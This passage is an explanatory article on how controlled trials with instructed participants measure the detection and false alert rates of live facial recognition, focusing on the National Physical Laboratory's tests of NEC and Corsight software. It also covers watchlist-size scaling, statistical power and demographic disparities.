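# Controlled trials of AI surveillance with instructed participants, and what they show about public use

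## AI surveillance, its error rates and the three kinds of test

AI surveillance is the use of software to pick out people, objects or events in feeds from cameras and other sensors, so that no human has to watch every frame. Its best-documented police use is live facial recognition (LFR), which compares the faces of people walking past a camera with a list of wanted people and raises an alert on a likely match. Other products are meant to detect behaviour such as fighting or loitering, concealed or carried weapons, or signs that someone intends harm. Police forces and governments often justify these systems with trials in which they recruit people, tell them where to walk or what to act out, and count how often the system is right.

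Live facial recognition (LFR) is already in routine use in Britain. Thirteen of the 43 police forces in England and Wales were using it by March 2026, according to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, and the Home Office plans to buy 40 more LFR vans so that every force has access. In *Accuracy and Equitability Evaluation of Corsight Apollo 4 Live Facial Recognition* (2026), the National Physical Laboratory, Britain's national measurement institute, tested the software on video of recruited people walking through real crowds. The software recognised them on 89% of the occasions they walked past, at a setting where it should wrongly flag about one passer-by in 5,700. Police chiefs need to know how far such results apply to ordinary use on other streets.

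On a sceptical reading, controlled trials show little about public use. Canmetin, Zaccour and Rocher (2025), in *Why We Shouldn’t Trust Facial Recognition’s Glowing Test Scores*, point out that accuracy on standard benchmarks is now as high as 99.95%, but that the pictures are mostly clean mugshots, without the motion blur, bad light and half-hidden faces of a street. They also object that benchmarks are too small to predict the accuracy of searches across a whole population, though this matters less for live facial recognition (LFR), where the list of wanted people usually runs to thousands. They credit the National Physical Laboratory with testing in live settings, but note that its sample has too few teenagers and no child under 12. Whether such objections invalidate a result depends on which error rate it concerns and how the testers obtained it.

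### From camera to officer

OSAC, a US body that develops guidance for forensic science, describes the whole process in its *Framework for Implementing Passive Live Facial Recognition* (2024). Police first assemble a watchlist of reference images, usually custody photographs, which the software will compare with each passing face. They then set up a camera so that part of the pavement falls inside its zone of recognition, where faces appear large, sharp and frontal enough for the software to use.

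The zone where a camera can recognise faces is small, because algorithms typically need between 64 and 128 pixels between a person's eyes. At 80 pixels, an ordinary two-megapixel camera covers a strip only about 1.5 metres wide. OSAC also advises mounting the camera at roughly 1.8 to 2.4 metres, much lower than most existing surveillance cameras, because a view from above obscures the face. Each time one person passes through the zone counts as one recognition opportunity, the unit testers use to count errors.

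As someone walks through the camera's view, the software finds the face in the video frames and converts it into a template, a string of numbers that represents it. The software compares this template with those of the watchlist images and calculates a similarity score for each comparison. If a score exceeds a preset threshold, the system raises an alert. Otherwise it should delete the image and the template at once.

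An alert goes to a human operator, who sees the street image beside the watchlist image and judges whether they show the same person. Officers nearby may then stop the person and check their identity by other means.

Errors can occur at each link. A taller pedestrian may block the camera's view of a face, so the system never creates a template. A custody photograph may score poorly against the same person ten years later. An operator may dismiss a correct alert. An error rate therefore means little without knowing which links it covers. The 89% above covers only the links up to the alert, because the laboratory test did not include an operator.

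### Two fractions and a threshold

The detection rate, called the true positive identification rate (TPIR) in the technical literature, is the share of passages by people on the watchlist that produce the correct alert. In OSAC's hypothetical example, ten people on the watchlist walk past and the system correctly flags seven, so the detection rate is 70%.

The false alert rate, also called the false positive identification rate (FPIR), is the share of passages by people not on the watchlist that produce an alert. If 1,000 such people walk past and the system flags one of them, the rate is 0.1%.

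The two fractions have different denominators, which is why OSAC rejects any single figure for the "accuracy" of an LFR system. Police statements often use a third fraction, the share of alerts that are correct. POST reports that 2,067 of the Metropolitan Police's 2,077 alerts in 2024–25 were true, or 99.5%, and that the false alert rate was 0.0003%. Ten false alerts at that rate imply more than three million passages. Neither percentage is a detection rate, which would require knowing how many wanted people walked past without setting off an alert.

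A company announcement that Biometric Update covered in *Essex Police resume Corsight AI LFR with 57 arrests, no false matches* has the same gap. Essex Police scanned 353,000 faces and made 57 arrests, but the number of wanted people who passed the cameras is unknown. It could have been 60 or 600, so the miss rate can't be calculated.

Raising the threshold lowers the rates of both correct and false alerts, and lowering it raises both. A system issues an alert only when a score exceeds the threshold, so a higher threshold removes some correct alerts and some false ones and adds none, while the number of people walking past stays the same.

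The National Physical Laboratory's results for the Corsight software give an idea of the exchange rate:

| Threshold | Detection rate | False alert rate, watchlist of 180,000 (observed) | False alert rate, watchlist of 18,000 (expected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 93.8% | 1.20% | 1 in 830 |
| 50 | 91.7% | 0.52% | 1 in 1,900 |
| 55 | 89.3% | 0.17% | 1 in 5,700 |
| 60 | 86.7% | 0.05% | 1 in 20,000 |
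| 63 | 83.1% | none seen | below 1 in 20,000 |

Raising the threshold from 45 to 60 lowers detection by about seven percentage points and cuts false alerts more than twentyfold, which looks like a good trade-off. The laboratory calculated the last column by running its test with 180,000 images and dividing the result by ten, because a passer-by compared with a list ten times as long has about ten times as many chances of resembling somebody on it. A false alert rate is nearly meaningless without the threshold and the length of the watchlist.

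The false alert rate is also an average over everyone in the sample. The College of Policing, the professional body for forces in England and Wales, suggests the rate should stay below 1 in 1,000 in most operations. With a watchlist of 18,000, the Corsight software is within that limit at threshold 50 for the sample as a whole. For the Black women in the sample, the expected rate was 0.267%, or roughly 1 in 375.

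The same threshold can also mean different things in different products. Campaigners noticed that Essex Police had promised to run its system "at 0.6 or above" to keep false alerts balanced across demographic groups. Biometric Update reported in *Evaluations of Corsight live facial recognition follow Essex Police pause* that this value came from tests of an NEC algorithm used by the Metropolitan Police, whereas Essex uses one made by Corsight.

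### Technology, scenario and operational tests

ISO/IEC 19795 is the international standard for testing biometric systems, which recognise people by bodily or behavioural traits. Its general part, ISO/IEC (2021), distinguishes three kinds of performance test. The differences that matter here are who controls the people, who controls the place, and who knows the ground truth, meaning which people actually passed the camera.

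A *technology evaluation* runs an algorithm on stored images or video, with no live participants. The experimenter can later run a rival product on the same files and compare the two fairly. The files are labelled with the correct answers, apart from labelling mistakes. The scores of 99.95% come from tests of this kind.

A *scenario evaluation* tests a complete system, including the camera, in a place that imitates the intended setting. It typically uses instructed participants, people recruited to pass the camera whom the testers tell where to go and how to behave. Because the testers decide who walks when, they know who passed. They can repeat the test only as exactly as they can recreate the setting.

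An *operational evaluation* measures a system at a real site on the people who go there. The conditions are realistic, but the experimenter has little control over them, cannot repeat them exactly, and does not know who most of the passers-by are.

| | People | Place | Ground truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technology | Stored images that the experimenter selects | Whatever the recordings show | Labels on the images |
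| Scenario | Recruits who follow instructions | A model of the real site, under the experimenter's control | The experimenter's own record of who passed |
| Operational | The public | The real site, outside the experimenter's control | Only as good as the available records |

Few police trials fit just one of the three kinds of test. The common design is seeding, in which testers put photographs of volunteers on the watchlist and send the volunteers through a real crowd. OSAC recommends it because no one can count the wanted people a system misses. The setting is real, but testers control only the volunteers and have ground truth only for them. OSAC uses the crowd itself to measure the false alert rate, because false alerts are so rare that measuring them takes thousands or tens of thousands of passages, more than a few volunteers can supply. A single trial report may therefore contain a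 detection rate measured on briefed volunteers and a false alert rate measured on the unsuspecting public, and the two rates deserve different degrees of trust when applied elsewhere.

The Corsight evaluation mixes the kinds of test even more. Recruits walked among the public in London and Cardiff in the summer of 2022, and the laboratory later ran the recordings through an algorithm that had not been used in those deployments. The laboratory classes this as a technology evaluation, which is correct under the standard because the algorithm ran offline on a stored collection. But the footage still reflects the conditions in which it was recorded, including the crowds, the bright sun and recruits who had been told not to look down at their phones while walking towards the camera.

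ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting* (2007), the part of the standard that covers technology and scenario tests, requires testers to state when an evaluation combines the two. Not everyone uses these labels as the standard does. According to the National Research Council's *Biometric Recognition* (2010), Disney, which has used biometric gates at its Florida parks since 1996, gave the name "scenario testing" to trials on real users in the live environment, which ISO/IEC would call operational testing. The people, place and ground truth are a safer guide to the type of test than its name.

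### What a good result is evidence of

ISO/IEC distinguishes between the internal and external validity of a test. Internal validity means that differences in performance come only from the factors the experimenter meant to vary. External validity means that the results represent performance in the intended use. Improving one tends to weaken the other. A tester comparing two cameras, for example, will want the same light, walkers and pace for both, but each of these controls makes the trial a little less like a real street.

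*Fundamental issues in biometric performance testing*, by Wayman, Possolo and Mansfield, makes the more general point that the result of a biometric test depends on everything present in it, including the participants' attitudes and the season, and that the quantity measured is usually a stand-in for the one people care about. The Corsight data support this. At one fixed threshold, the detection rate was 84% on one July day in Oxford Street and 93% on another in Piccadilly Circus, about a kilometre away. A tester who moves to a new street changes many things at once, and here the mix of recruits also differed between the two days, so the site alone cannot explain the difference.

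Trials with recruits also distort the base rate, the share of all passages that are by people the system is looking for. On an ordinary street that share may be tiny, and OSAC warns that false alerts can then outnumber correct ones even when a system performs well. In a seeded trial the organisers set the base rate by deciding how many volunteers walk past and how often. This doesn't distort the detection rate, which is calculated only from people on the watchlist. But it does change the share of alerts that are correct, so a figure for that share from a seeded trial should not be used as a forecast.

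Accuracy is how often a system's output is right, while effectiveness is whether using the system achieves its public purpose, such as finding wanted people or reducing crime. The ISO/IEC standard covers only accuracy. It excludes costs and benefits, as well as people who deliberately try to defeat the system.

A system can have a low false alert rate and still miss many of the people on its watchlist. *London expands LFR despite weak results from rail trial* (Liang, 2026) reports that London's rail police spent £320,000 on an LFR trial that scanned more than 500,000 faces and produced one false match and no arrests directly from facial recognition. One false match in half a million is an excellent false alert rate, but a system that never raised an alert would have had a lower one. The results could mean that hardly anyone on the watchlist used those stations, or that the system missed those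 who did.

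## How a trial with instructed participants is run

Testers can tell those two explanations apart only if they know which people on the watchlist walked past the camera, and the surest way to know is to send them past it. The National Physical Laboratory (NPL) did this alongside five police deployments in July and August 2022, when it made the recordings used for its Corsight results. It first used the recordings to test the NEC software the police were running at the time. In all, 401 recruits made 3,988 logged walks among about 132,000 passers-by.

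### Recruits, photographs and badges

Most of the recruits came from agencies that supply actors and extras. Mansfield (2023) explains in *Facial Recognition Technology in Law Enforcement Equitability Study*, NPL's report on the original trial, that the agencies had to cover ages from 18 to over 65, and that the Metropolitan Police offered volunteer cadets aged 12 to 18. The participants were aged 12 to 76, and about half were women. NPL recruited 111 Black people because it wanted to compare error rates between ethnic groups. A random sample of 401 people from the national population would have included about 17.

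According to Biometric Update's *London police paying public to test live facial recognition during live operation*, one advertisement offered £50 for three hours' work over two days and excluded anyone who had already booked the previous week's session. Participants signed a consent form that also allowed NPL to use their images in later evaluations of police facial recognition. Without that clause, NPL would have had to recruit again for each new algorithm. The Metropolitan Police keep a table linking names to reference numbers so that participants can exercise their rights over their data.

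NPL then photographed each recruit indoors in the style of a custody picture, facing the camera in even light against a plain grey background, and took another picture if the first fell short of the police standard. These photographs, taken on the day of the walks, made up the watchlist. They were probably better than the images police normally have. After resizing, they had about 200 pixels between the eyes, compared with an average of 130 in the real custody images that NPL used alongside them.

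On the street, each recruit wore a lanyard with a number and a barcode. They walked through the zone of recognition, had the barcode scanned and went back to the start, ten times in all. Each round trip took at least a minute, because the police software ignores a second alert on the same person within 30 seconds. Each scan added the recruit's number and the time to a spreadsheet. The final list had 3,988 passages, 22 fewer than if every recruit had completed all ten.

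The police were running a real operation at the same time, with their own watchlist. NPL kept the recruits off that list because constant alerts on them would have disrupted the search for wanted people. Instead, NPL saved the video from the police cameras and searched it for the recruits later.

### Counting the misses

On 7 July, according to Computer Weekly's *Met police deploy facial-recognition technology in Oxford Circus*, the live police system scanned about 15,600 people against a watchlist of 6,699 images. It raised four alerts, which police said were all correct, and officers made three arrests. As in Essex, the number of people on the watchlist it missed is unknown. On the same day, 71 recruits made 706 logged walks. When NPL later ran the NEC software on the footage, it recognised them on 90% of those walks and missed them on roughly 70. Because the walks were logged, NPL could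 look up whom the software had missed and when.

NPL ran the footage twice to get its two error rates. In the first run the recruits stood in for wanted people, so the watchlist contained their photographs along with about 180,000 filler images, which are real custody photographs of other people. Every logged walk should have produced an alert that named the right recruit, and any walk that didn't was a miss. In the second run the recruits stood in for people of no interest to the police, so NPL removed their photographs and kept the filler images. Any alert on a recruit was then false.

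The filler images must not include any recruits, since a correct match would then count as a false alert. In the original trial, NPL investigated six suspiciously strong matches and removed four people from the filler set. Staff also checked the false alerts by hand, using the scan times and the lanyards visible in the pictures. The log can also be wrong. If a recruit strayed outside the zone of recognition but still had their badge scanned, the walk would count as a miss, which makes the software look slightly worse than it is.

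Having each participant walk past ten times is an easy way to collect more data, but it does not yield ten times as much information, because someone who is hard for the software to recognise on one walk tends to be hard to recognise on every walk. NPL gives a standard error of 0.9 percentage points for Corsight's detection rate of 89.3%. If all 3,988 walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.5 points. The trial was about as informative as one in which 1,200 different people each walked past once.

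Neither rate includes the 132,000 passers-by. Some of them may have had a custody photograph in the filler set, and NPL had no way to find out, so it discarded every match on the crowd. This is hard to square with the Metropolitan Police's case for testing on the street, which was that controlled tests could not supply enough people walking past the system. Big Brother Watch, a campaign group that observed the 14 July deployment, told Biometric Update that it saw several wrongful interventions, including one with a French exchange student who had been in the country for a few days. Even if NPL had confirmed all of them, its false alert rate would not have changed.

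The size of the crowd is uncertain. Staff counted the people walking towards the camera in one minute of every thirty and scaled up the count. For 7 July this gave 24,000, about 50% more than the 15,600 that the police reported. The difference may come from faces the software never captured, different hours of coverage or rough sampling.

The crowd still made the test more realistic, because people got in each other's way. When more than 70 people a minute were walking towards the camera, the NEC software recognised recruits on 85% of their walks, compared with 91% at quieter times.

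### Replaying the same street

For the Corsight test, NPL ran the software on the 2022 video and compared the output with the 2022 log, so NPL needed no new recruits, cameras or police officers. It could rerun the same minute of Oxford Street footage as often as it liked, but it could not change the crowd or the lighting.

In live use, staff can adjust the settings as conditions change, but nobody did so during the replay. The police had also set up the cameras for NEC's software, so the results are a weaker guide to how Corsight's software would perform with cameras positioned for it. Mansfield adds that compression had visibly damaged the saved video in places, which may have lowered the scores.

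This let NPL compare two products on the same walks. The table shows detection rates at settings where each product recognised recruits on 89% of walks overall.

| Deployment (2022) | Recruits | Logged walks | Estimated crowd | NEC, threshold 0.60 | Corsight, threshold 55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 July, Oxford Street | 71 | 706 | 24,000 | 90% | 84% |
| 14 July, Oxford Street | 60 | 600 | 35,000 | 91% | 91% |
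| 16 July, Oxford Street | 89 | 890 | 38,000 | 83% | 85% |
| 28 July, Piccadilly Circus | 136 | 1,350 | 28,000 | 89% | 93% |
| 13 August, Cardiff | 45 | 442 | 7,000 | 94% | 91% |

The two products did poorly on different days. Corsight's worst day was 7 July, when NEC's software did slightly better than its own average. Corsight's daily figures each have a standard error of about two percentage points, so small gaps mean little, but a six-point gap on identical walks is harder to attribute to chance.

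Replay also lets testers adjust the software after seeing the results and run the same footage again, which officers cannot do during a live deployment. In Cardiff, 33 °C heat broke the cameras, and the police hurriedly put up a single replacement. Faces in its footage were smaller and less frontal, and the NEC software missed many more of them. NPL relaxed the settings that decide which faces are good enough to process and ran the video again, and accuracy returned to its earlier level. It then relaxed the settings for the London footage too, within what the servers could handle in real time, and overall detection at threshold 0.60 rose from 85% to 89%.

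With thresholds high enough to raise no false alerts on recruits, Corsight's software detected 83% of them and NEC's 79%. I would call the two products equal, because the NEC figure comes from the stricter London settings, and NPL gained the same four points by relaxing those settings.

NPL also photographed the recruits that summer with phones and ordinary cameras, and used the NEC software to compare about 4,000 of these pictures with the custody images. The right person ranked first every time. Leaving aside a pair of identical twins, only 13 of the correct matches scored lower than the highest-scoring wrong match in any of the searches. Staff had generally retaken blurred pictures, which helped, but the software, the people and the reference photographs were the same as in the live test, so most of the misses on the street must come from movement, distance, poor angles and other pedestrians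 blocking the view.

NPL has since reused the collection to test the Cognitec software that searches the Police National Database (NPL, 2025) and software made by Idemia (a second NPL report, 2025). Reuse carries a risk if developers get hold of the data. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026) finds that having the same people in training and test images can inflate measured accuracy at low false match rates by an order of magnitude. NPL gave its collection to the Metropolitan Police, and as long as the police do not pass it on, developers have no obvious way to train on it.

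### What a trial costs and whom it can reach

Paying the walkers was probably a small part of the expense. The work was also listed at £100 for four hours, so paying all 401 people would have cost between about £20,000 and £40,000. The time the trial took was a bigger burden. The Metropolitan Police won Home Office funding in August 2021. NPL agreed its test plan in April 2022, filmed that summer, ran the software in the autumn and published in March 2023. The process took nineteen months from funding to publication and included 34.5 hours of deployments.

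Pete Fussey, a sociologist at the University of Essex, notes in Biometric Update's *Police claims on live facial recognition bias not supported by facts* that some other countries have tested for longer. Extra hours would have helped only if recruits had kept walking through, since the crowd doesn't count towards the results. A longer trial could also have covered conditions other than those of the five sunny days. Sadek, Stockwell and Oswald, in *Evaluating the use of facial recognition in UK policing*, list performance at night among the things that still needed testing.

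Police cooperation is the hardest thing to obtain. The Metropolitan Police ran the London deployments and supplied the software licence, the server, the custody images, the cadets and a venue near the cameras. South Wales Police provided the deployment and the venue in Cardiff. NPL did the measuring, and a biometrics company and the University of Kent helped with technical review, so the police did not assess their own system. But a sceptical university that wanted to repeat the trial with its own recruits would need help from the force whose system it was checking.

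People who are actually wanted will not answer a recruitment advertisement, however much it pays, so recruits must stand in for them. The recruits' photographs are recent, and they have no reason to avoid a camera. NPL did not seek out people of mixed and other ethnicities, so that it could have more people in its three main groups, though 24 such people took part anyway.

Recruiting children under 12 would be controversial, since Big Brother Watch objected even to the cadets. But their absence, which Canmetin and colleagues criticise, probably affects the results, because shorter people are harder to recognise in a crowd. On the busiest day, the NEC software recognised recruits shorter than 170 cm on 77% of their walks and taller ones on 91%. A ten-year-old is far shorter than 170 cm, so the overall rate of 89% is probably too high for a missing child.

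### The indoor alternative in Maryland

An indoor test can be run without a police operation. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests biometric systems at a site in Upper Marlboro, Maryland. According to its archived description, *The Maryland Test Facility (MdTF)*, the site covers about 10,000 square feet and has three bays, each of which can hold up to 50 volunteers and be rearranged to simulate parts of an airport.

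The facility's 2022 rally tested something fairly close to recognising people in a crowd. SecurityInfoWatch's *DHS announces results of 2022 Biometric Technology Rally* reports that four camera systems photographed small groups drawn from 575 volunteers over 11 days, and ten algorithms matched the pictures, which made 40 combinations. The cameras had to photograph people who had opted in and avoid bystanders, whereas a police system on a street scans everyone it can.

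The current programme, the Remote Identity Validation Rally (RIVR), tests whether software can match a selfie to an identity document. According to Mobile ID World's *DHS RIVR Tests Selfie Verification and Liveness Detection on Consumer Smartphones*, 1,632 volunteers tried systems from 16 vendors on three models of phone. The best system made 26 false matches in nearly 8 million comparisons between different people. That total is consistent with comparing each volunteer's selfie from each phone with everyone else's document (1,632 × 1,631 × 3 is just under 8 million). Biometric Update's *RIVR results show targeted selfie biometric spoof attacks divide the field* adds that ten of the 16 systems met the minimum thresholds and five met the stricter goals. DHS has since moved to a second round, and Singal (2026), in *DHS puts numbers behind RIVR-2, details new deepfake testing*, reports plans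 for recurring tests and a third round that names the vendors.

Maryland has four times as many volunteers as the NPL trial, and its testers choose the phones and rooms, so it is a good place to rank products on a defined task. But the task is much easier than the one on Oxford Street, because a volunteer taking a selfie holds the camera, looks into it and wants the match to succeed, and no taller pedestrian blocks the view.

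## Measuring rare false alerts with a few hundred people

Street trials need something like the Maryland method of comparing each volunteer with everyone else, because a recruit who walks past a camera gives the software only one opportunity to raise a false alert, and false alerts are rare. If the true rate were 1 in 10,000, the 3,988 walks that the National Physical Laboratory (NPL) logged would have about a two in three chance of producing no false alerts. A count of zero would also be common at 1 in 5,000 and very likely at 1 in 50,000, so it would do little to distinguish these rates.

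For the Corsight software at threshold 55 and a watchlist of 1,800 images, NPL expects one false alert in 57,000 passages. To see seven false alerts at that rate, it would have needed about 400,000 passages, or 40,000 recruits making ten passages each.

### An oversized watchlist

NPL got round this with its 180,000 filler images, roughly eighty times as many as Essex Police put on a typical list. Comparing each of the 3,988 walks with every image produced about 718 million comparisons. Seven walks (0.17%) set off a false alert at threshold 55.

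A simple formula converts this rate to other list lengths. Suppose that each comparison between a passer-by and a picture of somebody else has the same small chance *f* of scoring above the threshold. The chance that one comparison raises no alert is 1 − *f*, and if the comparisons are independent, the chance that none of *N* comparisons does so is (1 − *f*)^*N*. The system raises a false alert whenever at least one comparison goes wrong, so:

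FPIR(*N*) = 1 − (1 − *f*)^*N* ≈ *N* × *f*

The approximation holds when *N* × *f* is small. Seven errors in 718 million comparisons make *f* about 1 in 100 million. Multiplying by 18,000 images gives a false alert rate of about 0.017%, or 1 in 5,700, and multiplying by 1,800 gives 1 in 57,000. The approximation is close even at much higher rates. At threshold 40, 10.24% of Black women's walks set off a false alert against the full list. For a list a tenth the size, dividing by ten gives 1.02%, while the exact formula gives 1.07%.

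The formula also shows why a tiny error rate per comparison can still be too high for street use. Computer Weekly's *Essex Police discloses ‘incoherent’ facial recognition assessment* reports that Essex cited a false match rate of 0.0006, which came from Corsight and does not appear in data published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). If the software had that chance of error on every comparison, it would flag about two-thirds of innocent passers-by when using a watchlist of 1,800.

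It is easy to lose track of the list length when quoting a false alert rate. Essex Police says on its website that the likelihood of a false alert is less than 0.2%, which it equates to fewer than one per 57,000 faces. But 0.2% is 1 in 500. The 0.2% figure fits a list of 180,000 images, and the one in 57,000 figure fits a list of 1,800.

The same problem may have affected the force's choice of threshold. Essex Police's *Live Facial Recognition* (2026) summarises advice from Paul Taylor, the police chief scientific adviser, on lowering the threshold from 55 to 51. He thought that a 1.7% gain in identifications was not necessarily worth a 0.23% rise in false alerts. That rise applies to the list of 180,000. On the lists of about 2,200 that Essex uses, it would be about one extra false alert per 35,000 passers-by, which makes the lower threshold look much more worthwhile.

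### Seven alerts from three people

NPL published false alert rates for each group of recruits. Nearly everyone walked past ten times, so multiplying the rates by the group sizes recovers the number of alerts:

| False alerts, watchlist of 180,000 | Recruits | Threshold 45 | Threshold 50 | Threshold 55 | Threshold 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black women | 60 | 30 | 16 | 5 | 2 |
| Black men | 51 | 9 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
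| Asian women | 53 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Asian men | 45 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| White women | 82 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| White men | 86 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mixed and other | 24 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All recruits | 401 | 48 | 21 | 7 | 2 |
| People with a false alert | | 27 | 10 | 3 | 1 |

At threshold 55, one Black woman set off five of the seven false alerts, on half of her ten walks. She also set off both false alerts at threshold 60. If she had not taken part, NPL would have seen two false alerts at threshold 55 and estimated the rate for a list of 18,000 at about 1 in 20,000 instead of 1 in 5,700. If another participant had set off as many false alerts as she did, the estimate would have been about 1 in 3,300.

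As with detection, ten walks by one person are not ten independent tests, because a recruit with a close lookalike on the list will set off alerts repeatedly and most other recruits never will. NPL allows for this by calculating each recruit's false alert rate and measuring how much those rates vary between people, which gives a standard error of 0.13 percentage points on an estimate of 0.17%. If all the walks had been independent, the standard error would have been about 0.07 points, so the 3,988 walks gave about as much precision as roughly 1,000 independent ones.

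An interval of two standard errors either side of the estimate runs from below zero, which is impossible, to about 0.43%. Normal approximations work badly with so few alerts, but the upper end gives an idea of the uncertainty. On a list of 18,000, it corresponds to about 1 in 2,300, which is still within the College of Policing's suggested limit of 1 in 1,000. The evidence that the average rate is within that limit is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it is 1 in 5,700.

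### No false alerts at threshold 63

At threshold 63, the software raised no false alerts on the recruits. The rule of three gives an upper limit on the true rate in such cases. If an event has probability *p*, the chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is (1 − *p*)^*n*. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 20 is about 3. So after *n* trials without an event, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/*n*.

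If all 3,988 walks were independent, the limit would be 0.075% against 180,000 images, or about 1 in 13,000 on a list of 18,000. If each recruit either always set off an alert or never did, only the 401 people would count as independent trials, and the limit would be 0.75%, or about 1 in 1,300 on the shorter list. The true limit is between the two. If errors at 63 cluster as they did at 55, the walks count as about 1,000 independent ones, and the limit is around 1 in 3,500 on the shorter list.

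NPL gives the false alert rate at threshold 63 as less than 1 in 20,000. That figure probably comes from threshold 60, where two false alerts scale to 1 in 20,000. Any alert at 63 would also be an alert at 60, so the rate at 63 cannot be higher. But the rate at 60 is an estimate that depends entirely on one woman, so "less than 1 in 20,000" is not a statistical upper limit.

The estimate is a reasonable best guess. NPL found that raising the threshold by 3.5 points roughly halves the false alert rate. Applying this to the 48 alerts at threshold 45, which are a much firmer basis, predicts about 1.4 alerts at 63 and a rate of about 1 in 29,000 on a list of 18,000. With 1.4 alerts expected, a trial would have none about a quarter of the time. The prediction assumes that the halving continues beyond the scores where NPL could observe it.

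### Which groups get the false alerts

At threshold 55, the false alert rate against the full list was 0.83% for Black women and zero for white men. NPL found that the variation between groups was not statistically significant and classed the software as equitable at this setting, but noted that seven alerts were too few to reveal a difference. Essex Police relied on the more reassuring finding, saying it was confident that a threshold of 55 gives an equitable response with no evidence of disparity in outcomes.

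Whether the absence of evidence matters depends on the trial's statistical power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if there is one. Here the power was very low. One woman set off all the false alerts among the Black women, so the group's standard error equals its rate, 0.83%. The two would be equal however many alerts she set off, so in this kind of test, false alerts from only one person can never make a group's rate significantly different from zero.

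The result is similar when counting people instead of walks. By Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, at least four of the 60 Black women would have needed a false alert, with none among the 86 white men, for the difference to be statistically significant. The trial would have had an 80% chance of finding at least four only if about 9% of Black women were prone to false alerts. If the true shares were those observed, one in 60 and none, a trial would need nearly 500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, which is more people per group than NPL recruited in total.

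NPL's criteria count a system as equitable when the differences between groups are not statistically significant, so a system passes more easily in a smaller trial.

Because there were so few alerts, NPL also looked at thresholds lower than police would use. At threshold 40, Black women had a false alert rate of 10.24% and white men 0.35%, and the variation between groups was highly significant. If that 29-fold ratio also held at threshold 55, the expected number of false alerts from white men in 860 walks would be about 0.25. Seeing none is therefore unsurprising, even if the disparity is as large as at threshold 40.

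Other tests found similar differences between groups. The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a test of the Cognitec search software, reported false positive rates of 9.9% for Black women, 0.4% for Black men and 0.04% for white people at a threshold of 0.8. This is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both tests used the same 60 Black women. NIST's one-to-one tests, reported by Computer Weekly, provide independent evidence. In those tests, an earlier Corsight algorithm, submitted in 2022, produced about 100 times as many false positives for West African women as for Eastern European men. Idemia's algorithm, the least biased by this measure, produced about 5 times as many for the worst group as for the best.

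The disparity at threshold 55 is probably real, although the false alert rates are small on short lists. For Black women, a rate of 0.83% against 180,000 images becomes about 1 in 10,000 on a list of 2,200.

### When dividing by ten fails

The formula assumes that every comparison is independent and has the same chance of error. This is not true of real faces, because some people have lookalikes. Argueta, Bowyer and colleagues (2026), in *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images*, searched collections of 500, 5,000 and 24,000 mugshots of Black men for the closest match to a person who was not among them, then put that match in a photo lineup. Witnesses were more likely to pick the wrong man, and were more confident in that choice, when the match came from a larger collection.

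As the formula predicts, longer lists contain better lookalikes, because more draws produce a higher top score. Dividing by ten gives too low a figure for the shorter list when several images on the long list match the same passer-by. The 180,000 filler images show only about 116,000 people, because some had several custody records. If a recruit's lookalike appears three times and all three images score above the threshold, a random tenth of the list would include at least one of them 27% of the time, not the 10% implied by dividing by ten. This error can only make the estimate too low, so NPL's figures for short lists are the lowest that a random cut of its long list could produce on average.

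A search engine may also work differently from the formula. Patrick Grother of NIST told Computer Weekly that false positives should grow in proportion to the list if a developer runs the search as a series of one-to-one comparisons, but that some developers search differently. Corsight did not respond when the magazine asked about this. NPL has so far published only calculated rates for short lists. It could settle the question with little extra work by splitting the filler images into ten lists of 18,000 and replaying the video against each.

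An average risk of 1 in 5,700, even if correct, can poorly describe the risk to an individual. The woman who set off five alerts may face a risk of about one in two each time she goes shopping if her lookalike is on that day's watchlist, and close to none otherwise.

#### The make-up of the watchlist

False matches mostly occur between people of the same sex and ethnicity, so who is on the list matters as well as how many. Drozdowski, Rathgeb and Busch (2021), in *Demographic Fairness in Face Identification*, extended the formula to cover this. For a passer-by from group *x*, with *N*ₓ images of that group on the list and *N*ᵧ of another, the false alert rate is:

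FPIR(*x*) = 1 − (1 − *f*ₓₓ)^*N*ₓ × (1 − *f*ₓᵧ)^*N*ᵧ

Here *f*ₓₓ is the chance of a false match within the group and *f*ₓᵧ the chance of one across groups. They tested the formula on about 13,000 people in a mugshot collection, using the open-source algorithm ArcFace. False matches were almost four times as likely between two women as between two men, and about a tenth as likely between a man and a woman as between two people of the same sex. Women got more false alerts when the list had equal numbers of men and women, but men got more when 90% of the list was male. The formula somewhat overestimated the absolute rates but predicted the ratio between the sexes very closely.

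NPL's filler images are divided evenly among six combinations of sex and ethnicity, with about 30,000 images of each, unlike a police watchlist. If 30% of the images on a hypothetical list of 18,000 showed Black men and 2% showed Black women, and all false matches happened within a group, the false alert rate at threshold 50 would be about 1 in 940 for Black men and 1 in 3,100 for Black women. Simply dividing NPL's figures by ten to adjust for the size of the list would give 1 in 1,700 and 1 in 375. Black women, who had the most false alerts in the trial, would therefore have fewer on the street than Black men, who had the second most, solely because of the makeup of the watchlist.

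A police force could work this out for its own watchlists if it knew their demographic makeup, but Essex Police does not routinely collect that data.

#### A check against the street

Results from Essex allow a rough test of the scaled estimate. Essex Police lists 16 deployments that scanned about 281,000 faces, with watchlists of between 1,872 and 2,645 images, and reports no incorrect alerts. If NPL's estimate were right, we would expect about six, and the chance of seeing none would be about 1 in 500.

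The most likely reason is the mix of people. Black women made up 15% of NPL's recruits and set off most of the false alerts. Weighting the groups by their shares of the national population would cut NPL's estimate to about a fifth of its value, and the expected number of false alerts in Essex to about one. Essex also attributes its earlier false alerts to poor watchlist images, which it says its software now rejects. In a neighbourhood where most people are Black, however, NPL's average would be too low.

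The force's totals are hard to use. Essex Police reports four false alerts in 76 deployments and more than 108,000 faces, or about 1 in 27,000. But it had earlier told Computer Weekly that it had scanned 1.7 million faces in its first 50 or so deployments. Four false alerts among that many faces would be a rate below 1 in 400,000. The list of 16 deployments also includes one with an incorrect intervention but no incorrect alert.

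#### What a longer list does to detection

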